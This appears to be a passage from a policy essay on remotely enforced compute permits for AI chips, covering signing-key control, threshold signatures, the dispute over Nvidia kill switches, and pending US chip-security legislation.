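Intel, or a server maker it had authorized, decided alone whether to activate a feature on a Xeon. Nvidia decides alone whether a customer gets another allocation of vGPU licenses. A customer who is refused can only go to court or buy elsewhere. That is tolerable when the refused feature is an accelerator, because the server still works without it, but the issuer of a compute permit would control whether the chip runs at all.

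### What a single key holder could do

Suppose five companies each own 200,000 AI chips that need weekly permits, and one of the companies controls the signing key. If it stops issuing permits to the other four, its share of the group's working computing power rises from 20% to 100% within about a week, even though it has bought no new chips.

It could also act less openly, by delaying a rival's renewals. The 29-day training run on 100,000 chips from the earlier example needs four renewals. If each arrived a day late, the rival's run would take 33 days, and the rival might never learn whether the delays were deliberate.

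Giving the key to a government would remove the commercial motive. O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are more likely to pursue safety without commercial pressure, and they want democratic nations to agree on the rules for large-scale AI computing. But governments have rivals too. Hendrycks and colleagues write that having advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power, and that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" and let it reshape the world on its own terms. A government that could switch off other countries' chips and keep its own running would be closer to that monopoly. Within one country, a small group of officials could use the same key against domestic opponents.

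A lock that governments require for safety could also serve the vendor's business. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers train AI on large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs, which breaches its terms of service, and that chip companies might use these mechanisms to restrict each product to its intended use. Nvidia already has considerable power before a sale. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that the company asks neoclouds, which buy GPUs and rent them out, for their customers' names and needs. It can also take back chips if a data center falls behind schedule. A permit could let the vendor keep making such demands for as long as the chip was in use.

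### Dividing the signing key

A threshold signature is one way to keep any single party from deciding alone. The holders divide the signing key into shares so that a set number of them have to take part in each signature. Most schemes rely on a fact from school algebra, that three points determine a quadratic curve and two do not. To let any three of five holders sign with a key d, the scheme uses a curve

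f(x) = d + ax + bx²

where a and b are random. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. With toy numbers d = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, the five shares are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key by computing

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Two holders could not work out d, because curves through their two points can start from any value of d. Real schemes use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division, so that the shares give no hints about the key.

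The holders never have to put the key together. In one common method, called BLS, the permit's hash becomes a point P on a mathematical curve, and the signature is dP, the point added to itself d times. Each holder multiplies P by its own share and sends the result. Combining three of them gives

3(12P) − 3(23P) + 40P = 7P

which is the signature that the whole key would have produced. The chip checks it against one public key, as it would check any other BLS signature. Threshold versions of ECDSA, the method Intel used, also exist, but the holders have to exchange more messages.

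The chip therefore needs no extra circuitry for joint approval, but its owner cannot tell from the signature how many parties took part. If one company generated the private key d and then handed out the shares, it could have kept a copy. The holders can prevent this by generating the key together, each contributing random numbers, so that nobody ever has the whole key. Alternatively, a chip could store five public keys and require three separate signatures. Each permit would then show who had approved it, but the chip would need more memory and have to check more signatures.

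### Who can approve and who can block

With three of five, any three holders can approve a permit and any three can block one, because the remaining two are too few to sign. In general, if approval takes t of n holders, blocking takes

n − t + 1

A holder can also block without meaning to, by being offline. If each of the five is independently unavailable 5% of the time, approval fails when three or more are out at once, which has a probability of

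10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%. Over a year that comes to about 10 hours, against 438 hours with a single holder. The other possible thresholds give very different results:

| Holders needed to approve | Holders needed to block | Share of time approval is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
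| 5 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% |

A high signature threshold makes it hard to approve a dangerous project but also easy to stop a legitimate one. If all five key holders had to sign, each of them could shut down anyone's chips by not signing, just as a single key holder could.

Intel delegated activation to server makers, and one server maker's signature was enough to activate a feature, so joint approval was not required. Adding more issuers of this kind gives customers more places to request a permit and creates more keys that thieves could steal, but it does not make any issuer's consent necessary.

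### Why the holders may fail together

The 0.12% figure depends on the five holders failing independently. If a shared event, such as a fault in software they all use, disabled all five for an additional 1% of the time, approval would fail about 1.1% of the time, almost ten times as often.

ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, needs at least three of seven trusted volunteers to unlock the device that holds the signing key for the top level of the domain name system. The volunteers have to be available just as they would for a threshold signature, although the device contains the whole key. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a signing session because a safe would not open. Weeks later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who signed nine months of records at once instead of the usual three. The system kept working,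 but only because ICANN temporarily gave its own staff more control. A permit issuer that signed nine months of permits in advance during an emergency would also give up its power to refuse them for that period.

If the key for issuing permits is split among five holders and three shares are needed to use it, stealing enough shares is much harder than stealing a single key, unless all five holders bought the same security hardware and it has a flaw.

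Political independence is harder to measure. If three of five governments were close allies, they could approve or block whatever they agreed on, and the other two would hold shares but have no influence. If several agencies of one government held shares, their president could give them all the same order.

### Proposals for joint control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chips could require several parties' consent before starting a risky training run. It compares this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorized code. Aarne and Petrie's study of international uses of flexHEGs considers agreements under which chips enforce shared rules that countries change through signed updates.

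If the holders approve each training run, they can favor one company over another, which is harder to do if they sign only general rules that apply to every chip. General rules could also stay in force when the holders disagree, so a country that refused to cooperate could block changes to them but not stop anyone's chips. The drawback of general rules is that the holders can't respond quickly to a danger the rules don't cover.

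For an agreement between two rivals such as the United States and China, a simple majority of five would not work, since one side would have three votes. Each side could instead have a veto, so that neither could approve anything alone. If each side had one holder that was unavailable 5% of the time, approval would fail 9.75% of the time. If each side had three holders and needed two of them to approve, it would fail only about 1.4% of the time.

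Joint control of permits achieves little if one company controls the firmware. Suppose a permit needs signatures from three of five governments, but Nvidia alone signs firmware for the chips. The US government could order Nvidia to sign a version without the permit check and install it in American data centers. Those chips would run without permits, while other countries' chips would still need them. To prevent this, the governments would have to share control of the firmware key as well, or build the check into the circuits, as in Petrie's embedded off-switches. They would also have to inspect one another's chips, since a country could manufacture some without the check.

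### The dispute over remote off switches

The argument became public in the summer of 2025. On July 23 the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the government explore location verification for advanced chips. On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had banned its sale in April and had just agreed to allow it again. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip and provide documents. It pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely shutting down chips as mature.

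The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had one. The worry still makes sense, because a Chinese company that depends on American chips can't easily inspect their circuits, and some American researchers openly propose chips that stop working unless a US authority renews their permission.

Nvidia responded on August 5 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a control for disabling chips remotely is a vulnerability whatever its purpose, because hackers and hostile governments will look for a way to use it, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

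Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting investigators listen. Its history supports only part of the argument. The best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users encrypt calls that the government could not decrypt, so it threatened the government's control more than users' privacy. A similar flaw in a permit system would let owners run chips without permits. Clipper also had a form of joint control, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department each held half of every chip's key. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so critics had little reason to regard them as independent.

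Supporters of chip security rules in Congress say they want to know where chips are. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked at a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive on December 3, 2026, whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

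Supporters also argue that tracking would help American exporters. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, says that without location checks, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more smuggling. It adds that a check based on response times protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even mandatory location checks could create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that use them.

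Nvidia's post attacks remote disabling, while the lawmakers mostly defend tracking, so much of the dispute is about different mechanisms. But O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could lead to "deactivating" chips found in countries under export controls, which is what the Chinese regulator fears.

### Nvidia's argument and its own licenses

Nvidia can already stop some of its customers' computing remotely by refusing to renew the licenses that their virtual machines lease from its cloud license server. Its 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining applied to whole gaming GPUs, and owners could not buy a license to remove it.

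Reber rejects a similar comparison in his post, arguing that "find my phone" features are not a model for kill switches because they are optional software under the user's control. vGPU licensing is also optional, in that customers who decline or lose the license can still use the whole GPU for standard computing. A compute permit would leave the owner no such alternative, so Nvidia can sell vGPU licenses and oppose a lock on the whole chip without contradicting itself.

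Users control a phone's tracking feature, but with vGPU software the customer only chooses whether to install it, and Nvidia decides whether the license continues. Nvidia evidently believes that a vendor can refuse licenses remotely without exposing hospitals and universities to unacceptable risk. That weakens the broad claim that such controls are always dangerous, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that they are dangerous in hardware, where the owner can't remove them and the maker may be unable to repair them.

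Offline licensing also differs from the kill switch that Reber describes. A hacker who learns a kill switch's stop command can disable the chip, but a chip with offline licensing accepts only permission to continue. Someone who stole the permit key could let smuggled chips run but could not use it to stop a hospital's chips. To stop those, an attacker would have to disable the issuer, block delivery of the permits, or find a flaw in the chip. Reber's objection to a single point of control still applies to an issuer that everyone depends on.

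Optional software can also become mandatory. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor the health, location and integrity of their GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. More than 100,000 GPUs already run it. None of its announced functions stops a chip, but these neoclouds can no longer decline it if they want Nvidia's GPUs. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies GPUs in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

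### US rules in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US rule requires an AI chip to hold a permit to run, and none of the main bills before Congress would change that.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the planned defense bill, not yet law | Location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | In the planned defense bill, not yet law | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
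| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Rewards for people who report smuggling |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In effect since November 19, 2026 | Government approval for large-scale rental of advanced chips to Chinese firms |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced, with no start date | Location-checking software at neoclouds outside the US |

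The Chip Security Act comes closest to the proposals for permits, because it concerns chips after their sale. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China.

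Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected in July, when the Senate prepared to include the act and two other chip measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as a new escalation in the two countries' technological rivalry. On December 3, 2026, Scott gave the last approval the three measures needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the full defense bill within days.

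An earlier draft shows how the act's supporters tried to reassure critics. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July of that year, accepts several methods of verification. A company could use signals to a trusted server, but it could also count the chips during regular visits or certify that they were all still under its control. The last two would need no change to the chip. The draft adds that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.)

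That clause is weaker than a ban, because it says only that the act does not direct an official to do something, without forbidding it. The draft also tells the department to study improved mechanisms and lets it require them later. The list of topics to study includes ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, though the numbering around that item suggests that the drafters meant to delete it. To rule out permits, Congress would have to say that the department may not require them.

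Location checks also reveal less than the debate sometimes implies. A server that times a chip's reply learns only the greatest possible distance to it:

distance ≤ speed of the signal × round-trip time / 2

In optical fiber a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 0.32 milliseconds puts the chip within 32 kilometers, or 20 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this is about the best accuracy currently possible, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur has not moved to China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait. The timing also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

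The Commerce Department's remote access rule does limit computing by requiring government permission, but it does so through the law. An overseas data center needs a US export license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the units in US export rules, under which an H100 counts for about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A data center that ignores the rule risks penalties and may lose access to new chips, but its existing chips keep running because they don't check for a license.

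### If the issuer fails, comes under attack or must refuse

A permit system has to keep running for as long as the chips that depend on it are in use. Features that Intel On Demand activated permanently probably kept working after the program ended, but if an issuer of weekly permits closed, every chip that depended on it would stop working as its permits ran out.

A short outage would be less serious. Suppose a million chips renew their permits weekly, at evenly spread times, and only when the old permit expires. A one-day outage would stop about 143,000 chips for an average of 12 hours each. At $3 per GPU-hour, the loss would be about $5 million. Owners could avoid this loss by renewing two days early, but refusals would then be slower to take effect.

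Losing the signing key would be far worse. The public key in Petrie's embedded off-switches is permanent, so if a fire destroyed the only copy of the signing key, a million chips at $30,000 each would become useless, a loss of $30 billion. If the signing key were split into five shares, any three of which were enough to sign, the remaining holders could continue after two shares were lost. The manufacturer could also build a second public key into the chips and keep the matching signing key in a vault, although a thief would then have two signing keys to target.

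An issuer would also be an attractive target for a foreign government. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, if they fear a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Attacking a single permit service might be easier than attacking dozens of data centers, and could stop all of them. Running the service from several countries and letting owners keep reserve permits could reduce this risk, but both take time and planning. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that successful attacks could do significant harm once essential services depend on AI. They suggest that a chip slow down instead of stopping. This would reduce the damage for a hospital, but a slowed chip is also more useful to a smuggler than a stopped one.

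A government can also order an issuer to refuse permits it would otherwise grant. In October 2019 Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts because of an American executive order. The customers had done nothing wrong, and many had already paid. Adobe reversed the decision three weeks later, after the US government gave it permission to continue. A company whose AI chips depended on an American issuer would face the same risk, and so would its government if defense or public services used those chips.

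Threshold signatures help against such orders if the holders are in different countries. If any three of five holders can sign a permit, then to stop one, a government would have to control or persuade three of them. A country that didn't trust this arrangement could ask for a reserve of signed permits to keep within its own borders. A 90-day reserve would give the country time to negotiate or find other chips after a refusal, but also time to finish whatever had led the others to refuse. Ninety days is more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips.
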